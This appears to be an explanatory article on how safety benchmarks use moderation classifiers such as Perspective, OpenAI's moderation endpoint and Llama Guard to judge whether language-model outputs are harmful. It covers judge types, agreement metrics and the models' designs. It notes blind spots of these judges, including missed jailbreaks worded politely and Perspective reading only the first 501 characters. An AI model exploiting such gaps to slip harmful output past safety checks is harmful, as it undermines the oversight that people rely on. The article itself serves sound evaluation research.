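# Moderation classifiers as automatic judges of harmful model outputs

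## Why benchmarks grade model outputs with moderation tools

Content moderation classifiers are models that decide whether text breaks a content policy, so that a website or app can block it or pass it to a human reviewer. News sites and online platforms have run them on readers' comments since the late 2010s. Researchers later began using them to test the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They send a language model harmful requests, run its responses through a moderation classifier, and report the share of responses that the classifier flags. Perspective API (a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary), OpenAI's moderation endpoint (a similar service from the maker of ChatGPT) and Llama Guard (a downloadable model from Meta) have all been used this way.

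A safety benchmark is a fixed set of such requests together with a benchmark policy, the rule for what counts as a harmful response. Applying this rule is harder than marking most tests of a model's ability, such as maths benchmarks, which come with an answer key. A few safety tests also have a key. *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes about 4,000 multiple-choice questions in which the model picks out the safe or the unsafe answers, and a short script compares its choices with the key. But the model answers the 21,000 questions in the benchmark's base set in free text, and no key can list every way of helping someone commit fraud, or every way of declining to.

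Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, judged the same responses for accuracy and for harm, but had reference answers only for accuracy. They studied language models that receive documents along with the question, and each of their harmful questions came with a reference answer drawn from Wikipedia. A language model judged accuracy by comparing each response with the reference, and its verdicts matched human ones 95 to 96% of the time on a sample of 100. They had no reference for judging harm, so they took a vote of Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and Allen AI's WildGuard. These are guard models, which are moderation classifiers that developers make by fine-tuning (further training) a language model. A response counted as unsafe if at least two of the three flagged it. The two measures correlated, but many responses were judged to be accurate answers to a harmful question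 without being judged harmful.

People can label clear-cut model outputs consistently, but the work is slow and expensive. For *SimpleSafetyTests*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) collected 3,000 responses by putting 100 blunt requests to 15 models, with and without an instruction to be safe. Three trained annotators labelled every response, and all three agreed on 92% of them. This took 9,000 judgements for a benchmark of only 100 questions. Vidgen and colleagues call the process labour-intensive and expensive, and think larger experiments would require automation, such as tests of many jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse). *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mentions one research team that paid its annotators $27.50 an hour. Benchmarks have meanwhile grown. For *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026)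 gathered 37,660 responses in Chinese from four models. Having three people label each response would have taken about 113,000 judgements. Instead, they had several models propose the labels and asked human experts to audit samples.

### Three kinds of judge

In this literature, a judge is any automatic system that labels a model's response harmful or safe. The crudest judge searches the response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the jailbreak attack as a success if it finds none. Ran and colleagues found that this was still the second most common method in the jailbreak papers they reviewed, although it mistakes a refusal worded in an unexpected way for a successful attack. Judges that assess the response's content come in three kinds.

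A benchmark can use a general language model with grading instructions as its judge. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Anthropic's Claude received the original harmful request and judged whether each response declined and whether it provided operationally useful harmful content. This approach is flexible, but every verdict requires a call to a large model, and somebody has to write the instructions and check them against human labels. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), which gives the high cost of human evaluation as a reason for automating, compared four commercial models with a panel of three annotators before choosing GPT-4o. Ran and colleagues add that almost every study words its instructions differently, so two papers that both report "GPT-4 as judge" may have measured different things.

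Some benchmarks use a classifier trained specifically for them. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote criteria for a harmful response, tuned a GPT-4 prompt until its labels agreed well with people's, and then trained a smaller open model, Llama 2 13B, to reproduce those labels. In each of fifteen rounds, they generated 10,000 to 15,000 responses, had GPT-4 label them, added those on which the two models disagreed to the smaller model's training data, and retrained it from scratch. Li and colleagues likewise fine-tuned a judge, MD-Judge, on question-and-answer pairs labelled under their own taxonomy (their list of harm categories). Such a classifier fits its benchmark closely, but building it takes considerable work before any scoring can begin.

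The third kind is a moderation classifier used without retraining. Vidgen and colleagues used Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard this way, and describe it as a minimum real-world scenario. Llama Guard can also work somewhat like an instructed language model, because its policy is part of its input and researchers can rewrite it, but with its default policy it belongs to this third kind.

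### Moderating and grading are different jobs

Platforms use moderation to decide whether to block a text under their policies. The platform's operator cares about what readers will see, and the text may come from anyone, in reply to anything. Perspective's main score, for instance, is meant to identify rude or disrespectful comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion.

Graders judge whether a response gives harmful help with a particular request under the benchmark's policy. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a jailbreak study, told annotators to read the request and response together but score only the response, ignoring its polish and concentrating on whether it would materially help harmful use. Yang and colleagues likewise distinguish the risk of a question from a violation in the answer. A clean refusal is safe even when the question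 is alarming, and a response to a question that looks educational can still be a violation if it provides working instructions.

Screening for rude comments and judging whether a model's output is harmful often produce the same verdict. A stream of racial abuse, for example, fails both tests. But the verdicts also differ in ordinary cases. A polite, well-organised guide to defrauding pensioners contains no insults or threats, so a detector of rude comments has nothing to flag. Ran and colleagues report a similar earlier finding that OpenAI's moderation endpoint may overlook successful jailbreaks whose wording is not overtly harmful.

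A moderator would also want to block some responses that a benchmark does not count as successes. The HarmBench criteria exclude vague or very short responses, as well as harmful responses that don't do what the request asked for. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether classifiers could recognize harmful responses that don't fit the request by pairing requests with harmful responses to other, unrelated requests, where the right verdict is "not a success". Llama Guard got 72.8% of these pairs right, and the benchmark's own classifier got 93.4%. A GPT-4 judge from an earlier paper got only 78.7%, so a large general model can make the same mistake.

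A benchmark's policy can even count a refusal as a failure. In *When Helpers Become Hazards*, which covers everyday dangers that a user has not noticed, a model earns credit on an unsafe case only if it points out the risk and explains it, so a bare refusal fails. No moderation classifier could apply that rule, because a bare refusal contains nothing to block.

Vidgen and colleagues warn that their results for moderation tools as judges of model outputs do not necessarily show how well the tools moderate live content. Likewise, moderating a comment section well is weak evidence that a classifier can grade model outputs for a benchmark.

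### Why researchers used the tools anyway

Moderation tools appealed to researchers largely because they were convenient. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) traces how Perspective came to dominate research on toxic language. Perspective was free and answered in about a tenth of a second, and Jigsaw would raise a user's quota on request, so a team could score a very large collection of responses. It took raw text and returned a number between 0 and 1, so researchers didn't have to design a prompt or train a model. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is also free. Llama Guard needs a machine to run on, but a team that downloads it can keep the same copy, which helps others reproduce the result.

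Reputation mattered too. Perspective had Google behind it and the *New York Times* among its users, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that this standing made it credible before anyone had validated it for research. Then came comparability, which may have been the hardest reason to resist. *RealToxicityPrompts*, a 2020 test of how readily language models produce toxic text, relied on Perspective scores, and so did the toxicity part of HELM, a broad suite of language model tests from 2022. A researcher who wanted to set a new model beside the published ones had to use the same instrument. Each paper that did so gave the next one a further reason, whether or not the instrument was the best available. (Jigsaw will close the service at the end of 2026.)

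How common did the practice become? Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and sorted them by hand:

| What the paper does with Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Tests it as a baseline against other detectors | 83 |
| Evaluates language models with it | 61 |
| Measures online discourse with it | 50 |
| Filters training data with it | 29 |
| Criticises it | 18 |

A quarter of the surveyed papers used Perspective to evaluate language models, the largest group among those that used it as a measurement tool. This figure is approximate because the category also includes studies that used Perspective to flag offensive test inputs, and because an automatic check of the sorting matched the original type of use for only about 80% of the papers. The survey covers only Perspective, so it gives no total for all moderation classifiers.

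Jailbreak research, by contrast, rarely used commercial moderation services. Ran and colleagues reviewed roughly 90 papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and list only three that relied on such a service, against 37 that prompted a commercial chat model. They explain that the services look for harmful content without considering what the original request was after. Researchers were quicker to adopt Llama Guard, which can read the request along with the response. Ran and colleagues cite six jailbreak papers that had adopted it within months of its release in December 2023. Researchers therefore first reused moderation tools for toxicity scores, then turned mostly to guard models for harmful requests. The three-way vote in *RAG-Safety-Bench* shows that the practice continues.

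### How to measure a judge

Suppose two classifiers each label the same 100 responses.

| | Second flags | Second does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flags | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| First does not flag | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They give the same label to 10 + 70 = 80 responses, a raw agreement of 80%. That sounds respectable, but most responses here are unflagged, and two classifiers that flagged at random would also agree on most of them. If the first flags 25% of responses and the second 15%, independently of each other, both flag a response with probability 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 and neither does with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375. Chance agreement is the sum, 67.5%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the two classifiers actually fill:

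κ = (0.80 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The Claude judge in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* had a kappa of 0.86 with a human annotator on whether a response gave harmful help.

Kappa treats both raters alike, so it doesn't show which one is right. To find that out, we have to treat one rater's labels as correct. If the second column heading now means "people call it harmful" and the third means "people call it safe", then 15 responses are harmful, 85 are safe, and the first classifier is the one being tested.

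Precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, is 40% (10 of 25). Recall, the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, is 67% (10 of 15). The false negative rate, the share of harmful responses that it labels safe, is 33% (5 of 15). The false positive rate, the share of safe responses that it labels harmful, is about 18% (15 of 85). Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 80%, but it can be badly misleading because a judge that never flagged anything would score 85% on this table, with recall and kappa both zero.

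These figures are all calculated from yes-or-no verdicts. Many classifiers instead return a score, and the researcher picks the threshold above which a text counts as harmful. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUPRC, summarizes the classifier's accuracy across all thresholds. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1, while one that scores at random gets roughly the share of harmful responses in the data, here 0.15. AUPRC values from two datasets are therefore not directly comparable when one has a much larger share of harmful text.

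A small experiment by Ran and colleagues shows why a judge should be evaluated on both precision and recall. It covered 50 attempts to jailbreak one model, Vicuna 13B, all with a method that appends a machine-optimised string of characters to the request. Human labels marked 31 of the attempts as successes. Perspective flagged only one response, correctly, which gave it a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.03. OpenAI's endpoint also had perfect precision but caught only nine of the 31, a recall of 0.29. Llama Guard had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.94. Jailbreak benchmarks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced a harmful response. That rate was 62% by the human labels, and it works out at 64% with Llama Guard as the judge, 18% with OpenAI's endpoint and 2% with Perspective.

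## How Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard score a text

The three tools disagreed widely about the same 50 jailbreak attempts partly because they work differently. Perspective estimates how people would react to a comment. OpenAI's endpoint checks a text against a list of harm categories. Llama Guard is a language model that receives the request, the response and a written policy, and generates its verdict as text.

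### Perspective

To score a response with Perspective, a researcher sends its text and names the attributes to measure. In Google's tutorial *Get started with Perspective API*, the request puts the text in a field called `comment.text` and names one attribute, TOXICITY, and the service returns a single number between 0 and 1. The other main attributes are severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat, and Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* also lists sexually explicit content. Perspective scores each attribute separately and doesn't return an overall verdict. It covers 18 languages and, according to Google's technical specification, returns an error for text in a language it doesn't support.

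A Perspective score estimates how likely readers are to perceive a text as toxic, insulting and so on. A comment that scores 0.9 for toxicity should be more likely to strike readers as toxic than one that scores 0.6, but it isn't necessarily nastier. Jigsaw trained the model on people's ratings of millions of comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. Its *Research* page lists several large public sets of rated comments, including about 160,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which 5,000 crowd-workers rated, and about 2 million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017.

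Perspective scores each text without the conversation around it, which can matter even for ordinary comments. In a study that Jigsaw summarises, hiding the context from annotators could reverse a significant share of their labels, but giving classifiers that context did not seem to make them more accurate.

Jigsaw used to train a separate model for each language. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a single multilingual model that works on bytes, the units in which computers store text. Most language models first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Deliberate misspellings and emojis fit such a vocabulary badly, and people use both to get abuse past filters. A model that starts from bytes has no fixed vocabulary. It turns a comment into scores as follows:

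1. It converts each byte into a vector, a list of numbers.
2. At each position, it forms candidate blocks of one, two, three and four bytes. It scores each block, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average. If X(b,i) is the vector for the block of size b at position i, and P(b,i) is its weight, the result is the sum of P(b,i) × X(b,i) over the four sizes. The weights are learned, so training determines which groups of letters the model treats as units. Averaging neighbouring positions then halves the length of the sequence.
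3. It passes this shorter sequence through a stack of transformer layers, the standard building blocks of modern language models, which update the vector at each position using the vectors at all the others. The version that Jigsaw deployed has 28 of these layers.
4. A final layer turns the result into one number per attribute, between 0 and 1.

Lees and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, they blanked out 15% of each text, in stretches averaging 20 bytes, and trained the model to fill the gaps. Half of this text came from web pages in many languages, and half from a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. In the second stage, they fine-tuned the model on 38 million records from live Perspective traffic, translated into several languages and labelled for toxicity by human annotators. Nearly all the task-specific training data therefore came from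 online discussion. The texts in the first stage were at most 512 bytes long, or some 85 words of English, while a chatbot's answer can run to many paragraphs.

The deployed version has 268 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small compared with any current chatbot. Jigsaw launched it in December 2021 for ten new languages. English and Perspective's other existing languages kept their old models at launch, although Lees and colleagues planned to move them to the new one over time. On English comments from Perspective's own traffic, the new model scored a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one 97.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the old model.

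### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

OpenAI's endpoint returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag for each harm category, plus one overall flag. A researcher who uses the overall flag as the verdict accepts the thresholds behind it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, shows the full output for a still from a war film (the endpoint now accepts images as well as text). Violence scores 0.86 and graphic violence 0.38. Violence is the only category flagged, and the overall flag is also true. The two scores add up to more than 1 because the endpoint estimates each one separately.

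*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI built the original classifier. OpenAI started with a small GPT model that had already learned to predict text and replaced its final layer with eight small networks, called heads. Each head takes the GPT model's internal representation of the text and returns the score for one category. Separate heads worked better than one network with eight outputs because the categories interfered less with one another.

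Five of the eight categories were broad: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three covered severe cases, namely sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. The definitions exempted some text on these subjects, such as sex education, neutral descriptions of violence, and hate speech that a writer quotes to comment on it.

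Much of the work went into finding training examples, because harmful text is rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled involved self-harm. The team therefore relied on active learning, in which the current classifier helps select the texts that people label next. They drew a large random sample of text from OpenAI's deployed products, masked personal information, and scored everything with the latest classifier. Annotators then labelled a mixture of random texts, texts with high scores, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. The team retrained the classifier on the new labels and repeated the process. In a comparison, about 40% of the texts selected by active learning had at least one harmful label, against 3.4% of texts selected at random.

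To check the labels, auditors reviewed ten texts in each category that annotators had labelled harmful and ten to which the classifier gave a probability above 50%. Raw agreement on random texts would have revealed little, because nearly all of them were harmless. Markov and colleagues also periodically split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to check the other half for suspicious labels.

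They filled some of the remaining gaps with synthetic text, using GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, to generate examples for categories with little data, which people then labelled. Earlier versions of the classifier had also marked the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, evidently because such phrases appeared so often in hateful training examples. To correct this, the team used hand-made templates to generate sentences that applied the same insults to groups of people and to objects such as a black blanket, and labelled only the sentences about people as hateful. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised the AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551.

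Public datasets helped less than one might expect because they consist mostly of short texts from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, while OpenAI's traffic was longer and often included worked examples for the model to follow. Markov and colleagues tried to narrow this gap with domain adversarial training. A second network measures how much the classifier's internal representations of public and production text differ, and the classifier learns to reduce that difference while still predicting the labels correctly. When the only labelled data were public, this raised the AUPRC for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281. Adding synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled production texts helped much more, bringing the score to 0.621 without the technique and only slightly higher, to 0.632, with it.

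The endpoint initially had seven categories, because OpenAI held back harassment for further work. By late 2023 it had eleven, with the addition of harassment, threatening harassment, stated intention to self-harm and self-harm instructions. The largest change came in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced a replacement classifier built on GPT-4o, a much more capable model. It also added two text-only categories, bringing the total to thirteen: "illicit", for advice or instructions on wrongdoing such as shoplifting, and "illicit/violent", for the same content when it involves violence or weapons. These two categories are the closest to what jailbreak benchmarks test. Older results for the endpoint, such as those of Vidgen and colleagues from 2023, come from a classifier without them.

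OpenAI also improved the calibration of the scores. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 break the policy. The new model also improved in languages other than English, which made up only about 5% of the original training texts. It did better than its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages that OpenAI tested.

The accuracy of OpenAI's endpoint varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a text AUPRC of 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Some of this variation may come from how common each category is in the test data.

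The 2024 model was still current in late 2026. Developers can request it by its dated name, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, or ask for `omni-moderation-latest`, which OpenAI plans to keep upgrading. OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page lists no newer dated version. From late June to late November 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists only one new moderation model, an image classifier for child sexual abuse material that is open to approved organisations. According to OpenAI's *Release Notes* (2026), developers have been able to get moderation scores in the same call that generates a response since June 2026. The request and the response are scored separately. OpenAI warns in its guide that a refusal can still be flagged if it discusses harmful content.

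### Llama Guard

Meta designed Llama Guard for conversations with chatbots. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Llama Guard* that existing moderation services suited this job poorly. None distinguished harm in a user's message from harm in the chatbot's reply, although users generally ask for information and chatbots provide it. Each service also enforced a fixed policy and ran only on its owner's servers. Inan and colleagues add that Markov and colleagues classified user prompts, not model outputs.

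Llama Guard is a language model, so its input is a prompt. The prompt has four parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Task | An instruction to check either the user's messages or the agent's for unsafe content under the policy that follows |
| Categories | A numbered list of harm categories, from O1 to O6 in the original version, with a description of what is and isn't acceptable in each |
| Conversation | The request and the response, each labelled with its speaker |
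| Output format | An instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second |

Llama Guard can give different verdicts on the same conversation depending on whether it is classifying the user's message or the agent's. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the agent recommends stealing one from a zoo. The user's message is safe, but the agent's is unsafe under category O3, criminal planning. The other categories are violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, and suicide and self-harm.

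The model also produces a score, though a user who looks only at the generated text won't see it. Language models generate text one token at a time. Before each token, the model computes a raw number z for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. In the tokenizer that Llama Guard uses, "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the first step settles the verdict. The score is the probability of "unsafe" at that step:

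score = exp(z_unsafe) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

After fine-tuning, almost all the probability should fall on the two permitted words. Choosing the more likely word is then the same as flagging every response with a score above 0.5. A researcher who wants a stricter or more lenient judge can set a different threshold on that probability. The model generates the category codes after this word, so they don't affect the score. To get a score for one category, the researcher puts only that category in the prompt and again reads the probability of the first token.

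Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, the smallest model in its family, on relatively little data. They took opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset about harmlessness and replaced the original replies with new ones from one of Meta's own Llama models, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team (staff who probe models for failures) then labelled each message and each reply as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, three-quarters of them for training and the rest for testing. About 53% of the replies were unsafe, including 4,292 about criminal planning, 222 about guns and illegal weapons, and only 96 about suicide and self-harm. Of the three tools, Llama Guard had the training data most similar to what it has to judge in a benchmark, but some categories had few examples, and all the examples were in English.

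Researchers can rewrite the list of categories in Llama Guard's prompt, but fine-tuning on a fixed set could have taught the model to ignore that list. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues altered some of the training examples. In some, they deleted categories the text did not violate and kept the label. In others, they deleted every category it did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise that O3 meant criminal planning.

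Meta has replaced the model several times since:

| Version | Released | Base model | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 11 |
| Llama Guard 3 | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | A 12B model cut down from Llama 4 Scout | 14 |

In the second version, Meta adopted a hazard taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and changed the first letter of the category codes from O to S. The third version added categories for defamation, elections and the abuse of code interpreters (tools that let a chatbot run programs). It also included a smaller model and one that accepts images. Llama Guard 4 handles text and images in a single model. A judge identified in a paper only as "Llama Guard" could therefore have six categories or fourteen.

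### One exchange in all three formats

Suppose a user asks, "How do I get rid of the wasps in my shed?" and a chatbot replies, "Wait until dusk, when they are all inside, then spray the entrance and keep your distance." A researcher who wants a verdict on the reply would send and receive the following:

| Tool | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | The reply, in the field `comment.text`, and the names of attributes such as TOXICITY and THREAT | A score between 0 and 1 for each attribute |
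| OpenAI's endpoint | The reply, in the field `input`, and the name of the moderation model | 13 category scores, 13 category flags and one overall flag |
| Llama Guard (2023) | A prompt with the task (check the agent's messages), the six categories, the question and the reply, and the output format | The word "safe", or "unsafe" and a second line with a code such as O1 |

In this example, Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint receive only the reply, which doesn't mention wasps. Without the question, "they" could refer to people, and the advice could be a plan for attacking them. The researcher could paste the question in front of the reply, but the tools would then score both as a single text. Llama Guard's prompt separates the question from the reply and specifies which one the model should judge.

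The outputs also leave the researcher with different amounts of work. With Perspective, the researcher has to decide which attributes count and what score is too high. With OpenAI's endpoint, a flag for violence alone would mark the reply as harmful, even in a benchmark that is only about fraud. If Llama Guard misclassified the reply as help with violence, it would output "unsafe" followed by O1, the code for violence and hate, so the researcher could at least see which rule it had applied.

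### Newer guard models

Other developers have since released guard models that benchmarks use in the same way. WildGuard, which Allen AI released in 2024, is a fine-tuned version of the open model Mistral 7B. For each request and response, it predicts whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. Benchmarks can therefore distinguish refusals from harmless answers, which isn't possible with a "safe" label alone.

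Google built ShieldGemma, also from 2024, on its Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. It works much like Llama Guard. The prompt contains a policy and the question of whether the text violates it, and the score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Its standard policies cover sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from 2025, has a third label between safe and unsafe, "controversial", for texts whose harm depends on the context or on whose policy applies. This describes borderline cases more accurately, but a benchmark that reports an attack success rate still has to count them as either safe or unsafe. If Qwen3Guard labelled 20 of 100 responses unsafe and another 10 controversial, the rate would be 20% with the controversial ones counted as safe and 30% with them counted as unsafe.

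Benchmarks don't necessarily switch to the newest model. The three that voted in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, published in 2026, all date from 2024.

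## What text is scored and when a score counts as harmful

A researcher using a moderation tool has to decide which text to score and how high the score must be for a response to count as harmful. Either choice can change a benchmark's result even if the model under test stays the same.

### The response alone or with the request

Some responses are harmful only because of the prompt they answer, so a classifier that receives only the response cannot detect the harm. For example, "Yes, that works" is harmful if the user has just described a plan to poison a neighbour. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, gave their annotators a similar case, in which a user claims that Jews control the global financial system and the model replies "I agree!" The annotators had to label this reply unsafe because it doesn't rebut the claim.

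The same problem arises when a model continues a text instead of answering a question. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) told annotators to rate only the words the model had added, but to read them in context. For example, neither "in nice houses" nor "in squalor" looks toxic by itself, but after "Poor people don't deserve to live", the first is toxic and the second is not.

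Pasting the request in front of the response can cause a classifier to flag a harmless response. If a user asks for something sexually explicit and the model declines, the joined text still contains the user's explicit words, and a classifier that relies on such words may flag it.

In 2023, Ji and colleagues tested Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint on pairs of questions and answers. They put 140 provocative questions, ten in each of 14 harm categories, to four models: Alpaca 7B, Alpaca 13B, Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Human annotators, GPT-4 with written instructions, and a moderation model that the team had trained on BeaverTails judged the resulting 560 pairs. BeaverTails is a large dataset of questions and answers in which annotators judge each pair as a whole, so a pair is safe if the answer removes the risk in the question. The team then joined each question to its answer and sent the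 combined text to Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint.

Perspective flagged harmless answers and missed harmful ones. The three evaluators rated nearly all of GPT-3.5's answers harmless, but Perspective still flagged question-answer pairs from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna in the sexually explicit category, whatever the answer said. It also consistently gave low scores to the Alpaca models' answers about terrorism, animal abuse, drugs and weapons, and non-violent unethical behaviour, although the evaluators agreed that these answers were harmful. Ji and colleagues attribute the false alarms to sensitivity to particular keywords, and the misses to a limited ability to take context into account.

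OpenAI's endpoint did better. It flagged the most pairs from the Alpaca models, far fewer from Vicuna and fewest from GPT-3.5, which is consistent with the evaluators' judgements. But in the sexually explicit category it also flagged one of GPT-3.5's ten pairs and two of Vicuna's ten, all of which the evaluators considered safe. It missed some other kinds of harm entirely, which Ji and colleagues attribute to its narrower set of categories.

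They concluded that Perspective was unsuitable for judging questions and answers, and that OpenAI's endpoint was less robust than their own model. This was a small test by a team with a competing tool, and OpenAI has since replaced its classifier. The input format also partly explains the false alarms, because the text that Perspective scored included the explicit question.

Llama Guard's prompt keeps the request and the response apart, but the request still affects the verdict on the response. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, took 100 safe and 100 harmful requests and replaced every response with a single space. A blank response can't help anyone do harm, so the right verdict was always "safe". The three Llama Guard versions gave that verdict the following average probabilities:

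| Guard model | After a safe request | After a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 62.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9% | 16.4% |

The models' scores depended partly on the request instead of only on the response, and this effect was strongest in the newest of the three. It is probably smaller on an ordinary benchmark, because real responses are rarely blank and a refusal in words gives a guard model much more evidence. But nearly all the requests in a jailbreak benchmark are harmful, so any such effect would tend to make the attack success rate too high.

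### How much of a long answer the tool reads

Perspective may not score all of the text it receives. Hartmann and colleagues, citing a 2023 paper by Talas and Hutchings, report that it scored only the first 501 characters of each input (roughly 80 English words), a limit that its published documentation omits. If a chatbot's 400-word answer opens with a paragraph of warnings and then gives instructions for harassing someone, the score may depend entirely on the warnings.

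Pasting the request in front makes this worse because the request uses up part of the limit. The questions in BeaverTails average about 14 words and the Alpaca answers about 61, so a typical pair would just about fit, but many jailbreak prompts are much longer. A prompt of more than 501 characters would use up the whole limit, and Perspective would then return the same score whether the model complied or refused.

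*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual toxicity benchmark, uses Perspective to score completions of up to 512 tokens. In English, 512 tokens is about 2,000 characters, so a scoring limit of about 500 characters would leave about three-quarters of each of the longest completions unscored. Splitting an answer into pieces and keeping the highest score would cover the whole answer, but each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

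Length can also matter within the part of a text that Perspective reads. Ji and colleagues found that Perspective's ability to detect harm correlated strongly with text length, and that adding text without harmful keywords tended to lower its scores. A harmful sentence could therefore score lower in a polite paragraph than on its own.

### Choosing a threshold

If Perspective scores five responses at 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, four count as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 and two at a threshold of 0.7. Both thresholds appear in published work, and Hartmann and colleagues found that studies often didn't report which one they had used. Researchers had validated the recommended thresholds only for particular datasets and tasks. Welbl and colleagues give 0.7 to 0.9 as an advisable range for content moderation, because the classifier is uncertain about texts with middling scores. A study that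 uses 0.5 therefore counts some of these uncertain cases as toxic.

A score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean that 70% of the responses with that score are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues report that, according to Jigsaw's documentation, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. Hardly any real collection of text is split so evenly.

To see why this matters, suppose that 0.7 does mean a 70% chance of toxicity when half the texts are toxic. This score must then be 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as common among toxic texts as among non-toxic ones. Now suppose that only 1% of a model's responses are toxic. Before we look at the score, the odds that a response is toxic are 1 to 99. The score multiplies them by 2.3, which gives about 2.3 to 99, or a probability of roughly 2%. The same calculation for other scores and other shares of toxic text gives the following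 chances that a response is toxic:

| Perspective score | 50% of responses toxic | 10% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8% |

These figures assume that Perspective separates toxic from non-toxic text as well in model outputs as it does in Jigsaw's balanced dataset, which is probably too optimistic. They also help explain why Welbl and colleagues describe the scores as calibrated while Hartmann and colleagues call them uncalibrated. A score that accurately estimates the probability of toxicity in a balanced dataset can be inaccurate for a chatbot that rarely produces toxic text.

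### The RealToxicityPrompts measures

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) is the best-known benchmark built on these scores. It consists of about 100,000 openings of English sentences from the web for a language model to continue. In the standard set-up, the model writes 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each opening, and Perspective scores every one. The benchmark summarises the results in two numbers.

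The expected maximum toxicity is the average, over all prompts, of the highest score among a prompt's continuations. If P is the set of prompts and t(c) is the toxicity score of continuation c, then

expected maximum toxicity = (1/|P|) × sum over prompts of max t(c)

The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* uses both measures and adds the average toxicity of all continuations.

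Suppose a model continues two prompts three times each. The first prompt's continuations score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the second's score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The expected maximum toxicity is (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55. The toxicity probability is 50%, because only the first prompt has a continuation above the threshold. The average toxicity is 0.30. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would reduce the toxicity probability to zero and leave the other two measures unchanged.

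Expected maximum toxicity avoids the threshold problem, but Perspective scores reflect how likely text is to be toxic, not how severe it is. RealToxicityPrompts interprets a higher value as more toxic text in the worst case, but a model whose worst continuations are all obviously rude, though only mildly, could get a higher value than one that occasionally produces something vicious but ambiguous.

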